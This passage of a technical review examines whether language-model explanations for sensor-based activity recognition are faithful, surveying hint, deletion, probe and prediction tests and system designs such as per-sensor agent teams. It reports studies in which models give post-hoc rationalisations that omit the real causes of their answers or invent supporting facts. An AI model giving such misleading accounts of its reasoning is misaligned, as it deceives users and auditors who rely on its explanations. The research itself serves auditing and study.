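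The gap was widest for the professor's opinion, where the keyword search with the panel gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. A response might mention the professor but give other reasons for the answer. The keyword search counts any mention, while Sonnet checked whether the argument depended on the hint. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by another.

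There were no human labels to show which method was most accurate. The strictest method is not necessarily the most accurate, because a judge can also wrongly dismiss a real acknowledgement.

The same ambiguity affects the word "cited" in the deletion test. Suppose an explanation includes "the motion labels are consistent with this", but deleting those labels doesn't change the answer. The explanation cited an input that had no effect if the remark counts as a citation, but correctly left motion out of its reasons if it doesn't. The auditor should therefore write down a rule for what counts as a citation before marking the explanations, have two people apply it, and report the results under both a strict and a loose reading.

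### Planting a flaw in the reasoning

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, changed the model's reasoning without changing the question. They wrote flawed arguments, each leading to a wrong answer, for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, law and table reading. They placed each argument at the start of the model's own reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with a normal run.

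A pair of runs counts as faithful if it meets three conditions. The reasoning and the answer must agree in the normal run. They must also agree in the altered run, unless the model openly identifies the flaw that made it change its position. Finally, the planted argument must change either the reasoning or the answer. Han and colleagues used only cases where the planted argument contradicted the model's own position, because otherwise a lack of change would be uninformative.

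Across 12 open models, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73.3% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 27.5%. Faithfulness was lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal questions (70.2%). The most common fault was a break in the altered run, for example when a model dropped the planted argument and gave a different answer without acknowledging the change. Accuracy was almost unrelated to faithfulness after accounting for the model and the task.

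The 49.7% is not a general rate of false explanations. Under the published definition, a model also fails if it openly rejects the flaw and keeps its original answer, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. Most users would want that behaviour. The rate also isn't comparable with the 30.3% of hint cases that Sonnet judged unacknowledged or the 78% from the invented clips. *RFEval* measures whether a model stays consistent after someone else's argument appears in its reasoning. The hint test covers only cases where the hint worked and measures whether the reasoning acknowledges it, while the 78% is a share of cited streams.

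In two model families, adding reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) after ordinary training on examples lowered the share of faithful reasoning, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. A newer version may give better answers with less faithful reasoning, so the tests need repeating after a model upgrade.

An auditor could adapt the method by starting the model's reasoning with "'Snort' means that an animal is present" and checking whether the answer follows. This works only with models that let users write the beginning of the reasoning. Han and colleagues found that closed models often treated the planted text as a message from the user.

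### Answers settled before the reasoning begins

A model may already have an answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a model's final yes-or-no answer from its internal activations just before the reasoning began.

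The probe's score is how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on three tasks, including spotting anachronisms and judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The answer is harder to predict in advance when the reasoning contributes to it. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most, the probe scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning raised one model's accuracy on that task from 65% to 90%.

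The researchers then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than random pushes of the same size, so the probe had found something that influences the answer. Some models then made up facts that supported the new answer. For example, one called a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible and gave as its reason that he is a basketball player.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) combined probes with hints in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, keeping only the cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint. A probe applied before the model began writing predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5-nano did from reading the finished reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning was complete did better than GPT-5-nano. A stronger reader might have narrowed that gap, but the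 reasoning still left out information that was present inside the model.

A model can choose its answer before writing any reasoning and still base that answer on the readings it later cites. For example, it might settle on "washing dishes" as soon as it processes "Dishes 0.31", then write an argument that cites the dishes. The cited label produced the answer even though the written steps did not, so deleting the label would change the answer. To find out which readings mattered, an auditor should edit the readings. Editing the written reasoning tests only whether the model needed those steps.

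Finding the same concepts in a model's written reasoning and its internal state is weak evidence that those concepts drove the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal concepts that five small models used when answering directly and after written reasoning. They then removed the shared concepts and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than usual to show an above-average drop.

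### The dispute over written reasoning

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's decisions without further checks. In their view, a faithful explanation must include all the important causes, and each stated step must affect the answer. They doubt that current models can produce such explanations reliably, because a model processes many things in parallel while its written reasoning follows a single line. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning, and found that 21.7% relied on the reasoning as a true account of the model's computation, as did 14 of 35 papers in medical AI.

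Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, set a more practical standard, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes-or-no questions about records such as a patient's age, chest pain and blood pressure. Other models then saw a second real record, differing in at most two features, and predicted the first model's answer to it with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

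normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations improved accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor could have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so chance variation accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

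To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the replacements preserved 88% to 95% of it. The models seem to have some self-knowledge, but most of the gain came from sensible criteria that another model could also state.

For the ten models listed in detail, about 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all the predictors got the altered case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, citing a principle of taking no active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve.

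The two papers, both co-written by Noah Siegel, are less opposed than their titles suggest, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit an important cause. The average gain gives an auditor reason to read explanations when looking for likely causes, but not to accept any one of them. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

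The prediction test is easy to add to the seven runs. Suppose a second model predicts the answer to one altered version of each of 200 clips. It gets 140 right without the explanation and 152 with it, a rise from 70% to 76% and a normalised gain of 20%. If the explanation made 20 wrong predictions right and 8 right ones wrong, the true improvement could be from about 1 to 11 points. Using several altered versions of each clip would narrow that range somewhat.

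The auditor should also try explanations taken from other clips. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used this control in a task about judging the size of a prediction error. Accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one written for a different case. These differences were small enough to be chance. Average confidence was slightly higher with either kind of explanation than with none. If explanations from the wrong clips raised the second model's score from 140 to 146, half of the apparent gain would be unrelated to the clip being explained.

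### What researchers have tried on sensor data

Several sensor studies cover parts of this protocol. Demirel and colleagues removed whole streams and measured accuracy, but did not compare the results with the written reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that lists of motion features had almost no influence on answers when a user contradicted them, but this result is also about inputs, not explanations. Zhu and colleagues checked whether explanations stayed within the data, and Rastogi and colleagues scored a model's reasoning by comparing it with a reference. An explanation could do well on either measure without describing what produced the answer.

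*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It examined the importance scores behind explanations of a patient's prognosis and found that they gave substantial credit to tests the patient had never had, and that this credit grew as more tests were missing. Language models that turned the scores into prose also made claims about the missing tests. Open models claimed far too often that a missing test would change the assessment, while a proprietary model tended to claim that the existing evidence was enough. Checking whether a sensor stream affected an answer therefore requires deleting the stream and rerunning the model, rather than asking the model what would happen without it.

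The hint rates, the *RFEval* scores and the probe results come from text questions, so applying them to sensor explanations is an assumption. The prediction results may carry over more easily, because a patient record with entries like "normal blood pressure" resembles a short list of classifier labels. But those records do not contain dozens of noisy readings from one microphone, and redundancy among such readings would make the effect of deleting a single one much harder to interpret.

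Gemini cited the nearly useless motion labels in all five explanations that Demirel and colleagues printed. A small experiment could start to test whether those labels affected its answers. Running the study's 120 clips twice with all the streams and once without motion would take 360 prompts. If removing motion changed the answers no more often than rerunning the same prompts did, the next step would be to remove motion together with each of the other streams in turn, in case the labels mattered only when another stream was missing.

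## Designs that tie the answer to the readings

Deletion tests can show that a system's stated reasons did not determine its answers, but fixing the system usually requires changing how it reaches an answer. Stricter prompts helped some models much more than others, and the intervention inside the model to suppress users' claims also suppressed useful sensor evidence. Developers have therefore tried different ways of dividing the work between language models and other software.

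| Design | What it fixes | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads everything | Nothing; it is the baseline | One call per window | It overlooks some sensors |
| One agent per sensor, then a judge | Overlooked sensors | A call per sensor, plus the judge | The judge gives too much weight to well-known sensors |
| One agent per sensor, then a majority vote | The judge's bias | A call per sensor | Dead sensors still vote, and one good sensor can lose to several poor ones |
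| Training on explanations built from measured input importance | Vague explanations | Labelled recordings and a training run | The importance scores describe a different model |
| A statistical model decides and a language model describes | Badly weighed evidence | Labelled recordings | The statistics can be wrong, and the prose can go beyond them |

### One agent for each sensor

*ConSensus* (Yoon, Malekzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three designs on five public datasets covering emotional state, sleep stages, kitchen tasks, gym exercises and daily activities. Each dataset has five to eleven sensor streams, and each test set had 150 to 360 windows. The models received summary statistics for each stream and one labelled example of every class from the same person. The main model was gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from 2025.

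In the full system, the same language model plays four roles:

1. A sensor agent sees the statistics from one sensor and gives an answer with a reason.
2. A judge reads all the sensor agents' answers and reasons, then uses its general knowledge to choose.
3. A vote-anchored agent receives the majority answer, which software has already counted, and must defend it.
4. A coordinator reads everything above and gives the final answer.

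The researchers built this system to address three failures. The first was that a single model overlooked some sensors. In one printed case, the sleeper was in REM sleep, but the single model answered N2, an intermediate stage. Its explanation covered brain waves, muscle activity and eye movements but not breathing. The agent given only the breathing data reported that breaths in lasted 1.39 times as long as breaths out. That ratio was 1.33 in the REM example and below 1 in the examples of every other stage, so this agent answered REM.

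The second failure was that the judge favoured familiar sensors. On the emotion dataset, it often followed the heart-recording agent when that agent was wrong and other sensors supported the right answer. The third failure was that missing sensors corrupted the vote.

| Accuracy with gpt-oss-20B | Emotion | Sleep | Kitchen | Gym | Daily | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.793 | 0.519 | 0.577 | 0.819 | 0.551 | 0.652 |
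| Sensor agents and judge | 0.825 | 0.580 | 0.605 | 0.964 | 0.559 | 0.707 |
| Sensor agents and vote-anchored agent | 0.927 | 0.592 | 0.597 | 0.960 | 0.534 | 0.722 |
| Full system | 0.880 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.967 | 0.558 | 0.723 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from giving each sensor its own agent. The improvement was about 14 points on gym exercises and almost zero on daily activities.

### What the extra arbitration adds

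With all sensors working, the full system averaged only 0.001 above the vote-anchored agent, so the coordinator added almost nothing. The full system beat both the judge and the vote on three datasets, but only by one or two windows each, and it fell seven windows behind the vote on the emotion dataset. With three other language models, the vote-anchored agent matched or beat the full system (0.713 against 0.713, 0.482 against 0.456, and 0.695 against 0.689). Since software fixes that agent's answer in advance, a builder could match its accuracy by counting votes and skipping all three later roles.

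Longer discussion helped in some cases. In ReConcile, the agents debate for two more rounds and then cast votes weighted by confidence. This method averaged 0.727 with the main model and 0.739 with the larger gpt-oss-120B, with which the full system scored 0.713. But it used about 79,000 tokens per window to combine the agents' answers, compared with 6,000 for the full system, and it did worse than the full system on both Llama models.

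The evidence for using the coordinator comes from tests with missing sensors. With 30% of the sensors missing, the full system was 9.1 points ahead of the vote. When the researchers removed half of the sensors at random, the vote's average accuracy fell to 41.4%, while the judge scored 59.9% and the full system 59.8%. However, the full system was then only 1.2 points ahead of the single model, so most of the benefit of separate agents had disappeared.

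The way the researchers removed sensors probably made the vote look worse than necessary. They replaced each missing stream with zeros and calculated its statistics as usual, so the agent for a dead sensor received what looked like a reading and still voted. Agents that run on the same model and see similar zeros may well give the same wrong answer. A few lines of ordinary code could detect an all-zero stream and exclude it, but *ConSensus* does not compare its method with a vote that does this. Its results are therefore a good reason to exclude dead sensors from the vote, but only weak evidence that a language model must arbitrate.

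A majority vote can be wrong even when every sensor works. Adding voters reliably improves the decision only if each one is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that agents built on language models often share training and prompts, so many can agree on the same wrong answer. A vote also discards how sure each agent was, so if only the microphone picks up a breaking glass, the other sensors will outvote it.

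Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Send Probabilities, Not Answers*, measured this loss with cameras. They gave each camera in a computer-generated room its own agent and asked whether an object was present. With 32 cameras, a majority vote reached 80.4% balanced accuracy, and a rule that accepted any single "yes" reached 73.3%. When the agents sent probabilities instead of answers, the team reached 96.6%. The team's score was:

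score = −[ln(1 − p₁) + ln(1 − p₂) + … ]

Here p₁ is the first agent's probability that the object is present, p₂ is the second agent's, and so on. An agent that is 99.9% sure adds 6.9 to the score, while one that is 60% sure adds 0.9, so the first counts as much as seven or eight of the second. The team answers "yes" when the score is above a threshold, which the researchers fitted separately for each number of cameras.

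In this experiment, one model that saw all the pictures scored 95.9%, well above the vote. *ConSensus* found the opposite, probably because the model could read pictures easily but struggled with long lists of sensor statistics. A builder should therefore test a single model on the actual input format before using a team of models.

Using a judge's opinion to weight votes can also work better than letting the judge choose the answer. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports that, on text questions with eight candidate answers each, weighting each candidate's vote by its place in a judge's ranking beat a plain majority vote by about 7 points. Nobody appears to have tried this on sensor data.

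### Reasons written after the count

A more serious problem for an auditor is that the vote-anchored agent's explanation cannot be faithful. In another printed sleep example, the right answer was N1, the lightest stage. Two of the five sensor agents chose N1 and the other three appear to have chosen REM, N2 and deep sleep, so N1 won.

The prompt then told the vote-anchored agent to defend N1 and to explain why noise had probably affected the agents that disagreed. The agent called the two sensors that supported N1 "the gold standards" and suggested that the eye-movement electrodes were out of place. The coordinator adopted this argument and concluded that the most reliable sensors agreed.

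None of those reasons affected the count. If two other sensors had agreed, the same prompt would have produced an equally confident defence of their answer. This design makes the system explain every error, as Gemini did in the workout clip. A faithful explanation would have been "Two of the five sensors indicated N1, and no other stage had more than one vote."

### Debate between moving and still

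*SensingAgents* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate team of agents for motion data. Four agents analyse data from phones on the arm, wrist and belt and in the pocket, using software tools that calculate quantities such as step frequency. One advocate then argues that the person is moving, another argues that they are still, and a final agent decides. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team identified the activity correctly 79.5% of the time on one dataset of seven activities, compared with 50.5% for a single agent that received summary statistics.

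Accuracy fell by 23.2 points when the separate position agents were removed, by 18.8 without the tools, and by 11.3 when a majority vote replaced the debate. The debate seems to have helped, but its two sides do not match the most common errors. The system confused sitting with standing, both still postures, in 22% to 25% of cases.

Zheng and colleagues also prompted the advocates to explain away contrary readings, for example by calling wrist movement fidgeting. The transcript therefore records arguments that the advocates were prompted to make, and the researchers did not test whether those arguments determined the answers.

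Each two-second window used about 62,000 tokens and took 23 to 83 seconds, depending on the language model. That is too slow for live use, because a new window starts every second. The debate needed no labelled recordings, and it was more accurate than two conventional classifiers trained on one person and tested on others (71.3% and 70.1%). With more labelled data, a conventional approach did much better: Rastogi and colleagues trained a sensor model on seven people from the same dataset, and it was right 99.1% of the time on two new people. The test conditions differed, but a builder who can collect labelled recordings from several people has little reason to use a debate.

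### Training on measured importance

TRACE-TS, the system that Rastogi and colleagues built, tries to improve the explanations through training. It prepares the training examples in four steps:

1. A conventional classifier learns to recognise activities from the raw signals.
2. Two methods measure how much each sensor channel mattered to that classifier at each moment. One follows how the output responds as the signal changes from a baseline to its real values. The other uses Shapley values.
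3. Software multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so a region ranks highly only if both methods agree. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5.
4. A large language model receives the highest-scoring regions, described by sensor, part of the window and strength. It writes a chain of observations, inferences, a summary and an activity, with links from each step to the steps that support it.

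A small language model then learns to write such chains directly from the signal. In use, only the small model and its signal encoder run, without calculating importance scores for the new window. The small model imitates explanations of earlier windows, which were based on importance scores for the conventional classifier. Because those scores described a different model, even perfect ones would not show what drives the small model's answers.

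Rastogi and colleagues changed the importance scores and retrained the small model. The last two columns show how well its explanations matched reference explanations built from the real scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training explanations built from | Accuracy | Match on observations | Match on summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured importance | 84.4% | 21.5 | 76.1 |
| Random importance | 82.2% | 8.7 | 73.6 |
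| No importance scores | 80.7% | 0.0 | 46.6 |
| Only the least important tenth of channels | 79.9% | 5.0 | 69.4 |

The model was most accurate with measured importance scores. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points without any scores, and random scores recovered 1.5 of those points. Half of the remaining gap between measured and random scores came from one of the seven datasets, USC-HAD. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

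The same dataset, USC-HAD, also affects the claim that learning to explain improves accuracy. A version trained only on activity names averaged 79.0% across the seven datasets, 5.5 points below TRACE-TS, but it was better on four of them. Its average was low because it scored 23.8% on USC-HAD, where TRACE-TS scored 68.6%. On the other six datasets, it averaged 88.2% and TRACE-TS averaged 87.1%. The low USC-HAD score seems more likely to reflect a failed training run than a general benefit of explanations, and repeating the run would settle the question.

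The match scores suggest a weak link between what an explanation cites and what it concludes. Training on random scores more than halved the match on observations but lowered the match on summaries by only 2.5 points. The weak link may be harmless, since many parts of a walking signal show the same rhythm and could support the same summary. But the model could also be picking an activity first and then writing the summary that usually goes with it.

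### Why readers' preference is not enough

Five annotators compared pairs of explanations without knowing which version had produced each one. They preferred TRACE-TS to the version without importance scores in 82.4% of 250 judgments, or 91.2% of those that were not ties. Excluding ties, they preferred it in 96.6% of judgments on the OPPORTUNITY dataset and 100% on MHEALTH.

Those last two figures come from only six OPPORTUNITY windows and two MHEALTH windows. Five annotators judged each window, and the published percentages match the total of 250 judgments only if 30 were for OPPORTUNITY and 10 for MHEALTH. The overall result is more reliable, though it still covers only 50 windows.

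A larger study of the same kind would still not show that the explanations are faithful. Annotators can judge whether an explanation is clear, specific and consistent with the signal, but they cannot see which parts of the signal produced the answer. A model could recognise jogging from the belt sensor but explain its answer with an accurate description of the wrist sensor's readings. Annotators could reasonably find this explanation convincing even though it gives the wrong reason for the answer.

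The comparison also doesn't show why readers preferred TRACE-TS. The other version learned from explanations with no measured regions to describe, so its text may have been less specific. A better control would be the version trained on random scores, whose explanations should sound just as specific. If readers still preferred TRACE-TS by a similar margin, specificity alone would not explain their preference.

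An auditor can adapt the deletion test for cited and uncited streams to test whether an explanation is faithful to the signal. The auditor replaces regions of the signal with ordinary stretches of the same length from another window.

### Letting statistics decide

The remaining design makes the decision without the language model. *RAG-HAR+* (Karunarathna, Sivaroopan and colleagues, 2026) does this for most windows. Its software finds the labelled windows most similar to a new one and takes a vote among their labels. A language model decides only when the vote is tied, which happened for 191 of 4,475 windows across six datasets. The language model raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by between 0.1 and 3.3 points.

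The system used 97.7% fewer tokens than an earlier version that sent every window to the language model, and it took between 0.4 and 2 seconds per window. Accuracy rose on four datasets and fell by up to 5 points on two others, but the method for finding similar windows had also changed. The system treats a narrow win the same as a unanimous one, so any description of the result should include the vote shares.

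In the strict version of this design, software calculates the reference posterior from labelled recordings and passes the language model a short record of the result, so the language model does not make the decision itself. The record below uses the invented figures for the workout clip and even prior odds, and assumes the motion labels were uninformative.

| Part of the record | Content | What the language model may do with it |
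|---|---|---|
| Result | Pets 53%, workout 47%; plausible range for pets 33% to 84% | Copy the figures, including the range |
| Evidence for pets | Three "Snort" labels, together 4.5 to 1 | Name the label without turning it into an animal |
| Evidence for a workout | Heavy breathing in the captions, 4 to 1 | Give it nearly equal weight |
| No effect | Motion labels, 1 to 1 | Leave them out or call them uninformative |

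The language model may choose the wording and answer follow-up questions, but it must not change the answer, the probabilities, the direction or order of the evidence, or the list of readings that counted. An acceptable description would be: "The readings do not settle whether the wearer was playing with a pet (53%, plausible range 33% to 84%) or working out (47%). 'Snort' labels favour a pet, and heavy breathing favours a workout by almost as much."

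In this design, the likelihood ratios and the prior are the whole calculation, so a description that reports them accurately gives the real reasons for the answer. For a more complicated classifier, importance scores only summarise the calculation, so a description based on them can be no more faithful than the scores are.

### How the description can still overstate

Suppose the language model receives that record and writes: "The wearer was probably playing with a pet. An animal snorted several times, and the wearer bent down to it." The answer names the more probable activity, but "probably" doesn't show how close the two probabilities were. The second sentence reports a label as an event and uses the motion labels as evidence, although the statistics had given them no weight. The answer also omits the breathing.

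*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports errors of this kind. Five language models explained decisions about credit, education and employment that a conventional classifier had made. Each model received the person's details, averages for accepted applicants, the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three most important factors with their scores. The models still made plausible but false statements, and some personal details triggered such statements more than others. Using a more faithful language model removed the resulting differences between social groups.

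The prompts sometimes included a person's sex, age or similar characteristics, which the classifier had not used. Including them changed how much the explanations for some groups covered and how negative they sounded. In a sensor system, the record should likewise leave out facts that the calculation did not use, such as the wearer's age, because the language model may use them in its explanation.

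Software can catch some of these errors before anyone reads the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts the rank, direction and value of each factor from an explanation, compares them with the original table and sends mistakes back for correction. It would flag an explanation that wrongly presented the breathing as evidence for a pet. It could easily miss "the wearer bent down to it", because an invented event has no row in the table. Such sentences still need the claim check.

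A builder can also test whether the description depends on the record. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which describes a system that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, replaced the system's trained predictor with a random one and compared 30 pairs of explanations. The two sets agreed very little, which is good evidence that the language model was using the numbers and not just general knowledge of chemistry. The paper goes too far in calling the explanations strictly faithful, since text can change with the numbers and still misreport them. The equivalent test for the workout clip would swap the evidence, so that "Snort" favoured a workout and breathing favoured a pet. If the description still treated "Snort" as a sign of an animal, it would be based on the word and not the record.

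If the labelled recordings are too few or come from people unlike the wearer, the language model may accurately describe a wrong probability, and none of these checks can correct that error. A shortage of suitable recordings is the main reason to consider sensor agents instead.

A fixed template would report a record as short as this one without any risk of inventing details. A language model is more useful for condensing hours of such records or answering a user's questions about them, though longer texts give it more chances to add claims that the statistics do not support.

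## Deciding when to withhold an answer and how to express doubt

The statistical record for the workout clip gave pets a probability of 53%. A system that named pets on that evidence would be wrong almost half the time. It needs a rule for abstention (declining to name an answer when the evidence is too weak) and a way to tell the reader what remains in doubt.

### Finding the threshold from the costs

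Suppose a wrong answer costs 5, abstaining costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering costs 5 × (1 − p) on average. That is 1.5 when p is 70%, which is worse than abstaining, and 0.5 when p is 90%, which is better. The two options cost the same when:

5 × (1 − p) = 1, so p = 80%

The system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct exceeds 1 − (penalty for abstaining ÷ penalty for a wrong answer). If the penalty for abstaining is 1, the threshold is 80% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 5, and 95% when it is 20.

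Language models also have their own thresholds for withholding an answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. That happens to be close to 80%, but a model can't account for how harmful a wrong or withheld answer would be unless someone tells it, so the builder should set the threshold in software.

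The rule also works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. If a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will give those answers under the rule and incur an average penalty of 2, twice the penalty for abstaining.

### Choosing the threshold on labelled clips

When the confidence is not calibrated, labelled clips can show which threshold costs least. These are invented results for 200 clips and an overconfident model:

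| Answer if confidence is at least | Clips answered | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of the answers this row adds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 (30%) | 95% | 95% | 155 |
| 90% | 100 (50%) | 91% | 85% | 145 |
| 80% | 150 (75%) | 84% | 70% | 170 |
| 0% | 200 (100%) | 73% | 40% | 270 |

Plotting the share of clips answered against the accuracy of those answers shows how much accuracy the builder gives up to answer more clips. Here, the total penalty is lowest at a threshold of 90%. Lowering the threshold to 80% adds 50 answers that are right only 70% of the time, which is hard to see from the overall accuracy of 84%. Answering one of these extra clips carries an average penalty of 1.5, compared with 1 for withholding the answer.

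With only fifty clips, the 95% interval for that 70% runs from about 57% to 83%, so the better threshold could still be 80%. The builder should also check the chosen threshold on people whose clips were not used to choose it.

A common shortcut is to count mistakes without weighing how serious each kind is. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) uses the threshold that minimises the number of right answers withheld plus the number of wrong answers given. This treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which amounts to answering whenever the true probability of being right is above 50%. On the invented clips, this method would select a threshold of 80%.

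### Weak, contradictory and missing evidence

One threshold can work well overall but badly for one kind of evidence. Suppose the model answers 100 clips at the 90% threshold. In 80 of them the streams agree, and 77 of those answers are right. In the other 20 the streams contradict each other, and only 14 answers are right. Answering those 20 gives a total penalty of 30, compared with 20 for withholding them, so contradictory clips need a stricter threshold.

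The builder can create all three conditions from labelled clips by drawing labels at their usual frequencies (weak evidence), taking one stream from another activity (contradictory evidence), or marking a stream "not available" (missing evidence). A clip without motion labels may still have clear sounds, so withholding an answer is not always right, and the builder can instead test whether the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does.

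Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, ran this kind of test on written clinical cases. They showed a model different parts of the same case and sampled ten answers to each version to see how often it was right. Before answering, the model also had to choose between answering and seeking more information. The probability it gave to answering was the "raw" score, and the researchers then trained the model to make that score match its success rate. One printed case is a newborn with a blocked bowel, whose diagnosis depends on a biopsy:

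| What Qwen3.5-9B received | Answers that were right | Raw score | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

With a threshold of 80%, a model using the raw score would answer every time, while one using the trained score would answer only once it had the biopsy result. The trained score is still too high when the model has only the history, but not high enough to cause a wrong decision.

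The benefit varied between tasks. On cases from the US medical licensing exam, the model answered only the 10% with the highest confidence. Ranking cases by its stated confidence gave 74.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the raw score and 99.1% for the trained score. On emergency admissions with only four possible diagnoses, the accuracies were 95.3%, 97.2% and 100%, respectively. A threshold that works for one list of activities may therefore fail on another. Rescaling the raw score to fit labelled cases improved its calibration but could not raise these accuracies, because it could not change which cases ranked highest.

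### When none of the options is right

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 only 19.2%.

However, GPT-5 stated lower confidence in its wrong answers than GPT-4o did. It gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. Withholding every answer with a stated confidence below 0.8 would have stopped most of GPT-5's wrong answers, even though the model rarely abstained by itself. It would also have stopped many right answers, because GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only 0.81.

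The researchers also added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 0.909 without a warning to 0.895 with the strongest one. They describe this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence about the same, because the warnings removed nothing from the questions and accuracy did not fall.

The abstention option also described the situation poorly, because the question still contained all its clinical details and lacked only the right option. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested difficult real cases from a medical journal and found that the wording of the abstention option matters a great deal. When no listed diagnosis was right, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time.

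They also found that adding "I don't know" to the options could increase wrong answers. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for medical questions in *Knowing When to Abstain*, where an explicit option to abstain made models safer and helped more than larger models or more elaborate prompts did. Because these findings conflict, a builder has to test the option on the actual system. A sensor prompt should offer "none of these activities" and "the evidence is too weak" as separate options, because a clear recording of an unlisted activity is different from a recording too unclear to identify.

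Newer models can have the same problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a pilot study of legal questions in which GPT-6 Luna picked an answer for 60% of the items that had no right one, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Withholding answers with confidence below 0.90 removed many of these errors, but finding that threshold required labelled data.

### Stated confidence, repeated runs or a separate score

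| Source of the score | What it requires | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | One more line in the prompt | It can be high for wrong answers |
| Agreement across repeated runs | Perhaps 20 runs per clip, with random variation switched on | A consistent misreading produces full agreement |
| Separate statistical score | Labelled recordings | It can be wrong for people unlike those in the recordings |

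A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, but it may measure something other than accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. In four models without a reasoning stage, numerical confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one only 51% to 68% of the time (chance is 50%). The probability that the model assigned to its chosen option did better, at 62% to 80%, but many commercial systems do not reveal it. Stated confidence was usually better at predicting whether the model would give its answer rather than abstain than at predicting whether the answer was right. Withholding answers below a confidence threshold may therefore partly reproduce the model's own choices about when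 to answer.

Agreement across repeated runs is often a better guide than the model's stated confidence. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) found that stated confidence performed worse than a measure of how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning. But if a model answers "playing with pets" in 18 of 20 runs, the 90% measures how stable the answer is, not how likely it is to be correct. If every run misreads "Snort" as an animal, more runs won't reveal the mistake. The share of runs that agree therefore needs to be checked against labelled clips, like any other score.

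A separate score can come from the reference posterior or from a check on the signals themselves. *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a monitor for wearable stress detection that checks whether a person's signals vary together as they normally do when that person is not stressed. It sends unusual windows for separate handling, whatever the classifier's answer. This could catch signals that each look clean but contradict each other. Because its windows overlap, the method cannot give a formal guarantee about its error rate.

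Software should apply the threshold to such a score directly, because a language model may not act on a score in its prompt. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Derived Measurements Mislead*, gave Qwen3-8B heart-rhythm labels from a pulse sensor. They selected 300 recordings in which the label was "regular" but an electrocardiogram showed an irregular rhythm. The model accepted all 300 labels, which is unsurprising because it never saw the electrocardiogram. The recordings were chosen to be difficult, so the result does not show how common the error is.

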